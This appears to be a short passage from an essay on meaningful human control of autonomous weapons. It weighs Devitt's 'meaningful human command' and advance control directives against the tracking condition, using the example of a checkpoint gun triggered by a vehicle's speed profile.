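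Devitt's idea of meaningful human command, with its advance control directive, starts with that person. It suits armed forces, whose commanders already give orders for events they will not see. It also makes the tracing condition easier to meet, because the directive records who decided what and what they knew at the time. But it puts more weight than tracking does on the quality of the authorisation, and less on whether the weapon distinguishes the right people from the wrong ones. Even if a commander authorised the speed profile carefully and sincerely, the gun would still fire at a father driving a sick child to hospital.

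The directive could require the supervisor to stop the gun whenever he can't tell what a driver intends, and specify how long he should wait for the guard down the road to answer. The commander would have to rehearse that order with supervisors who don't know the driver's intent, including cases in which the driver turns out to be a bomber. The commander would then have to decide whether to accept the risk to the soldiers at the barrier or move them farther back.
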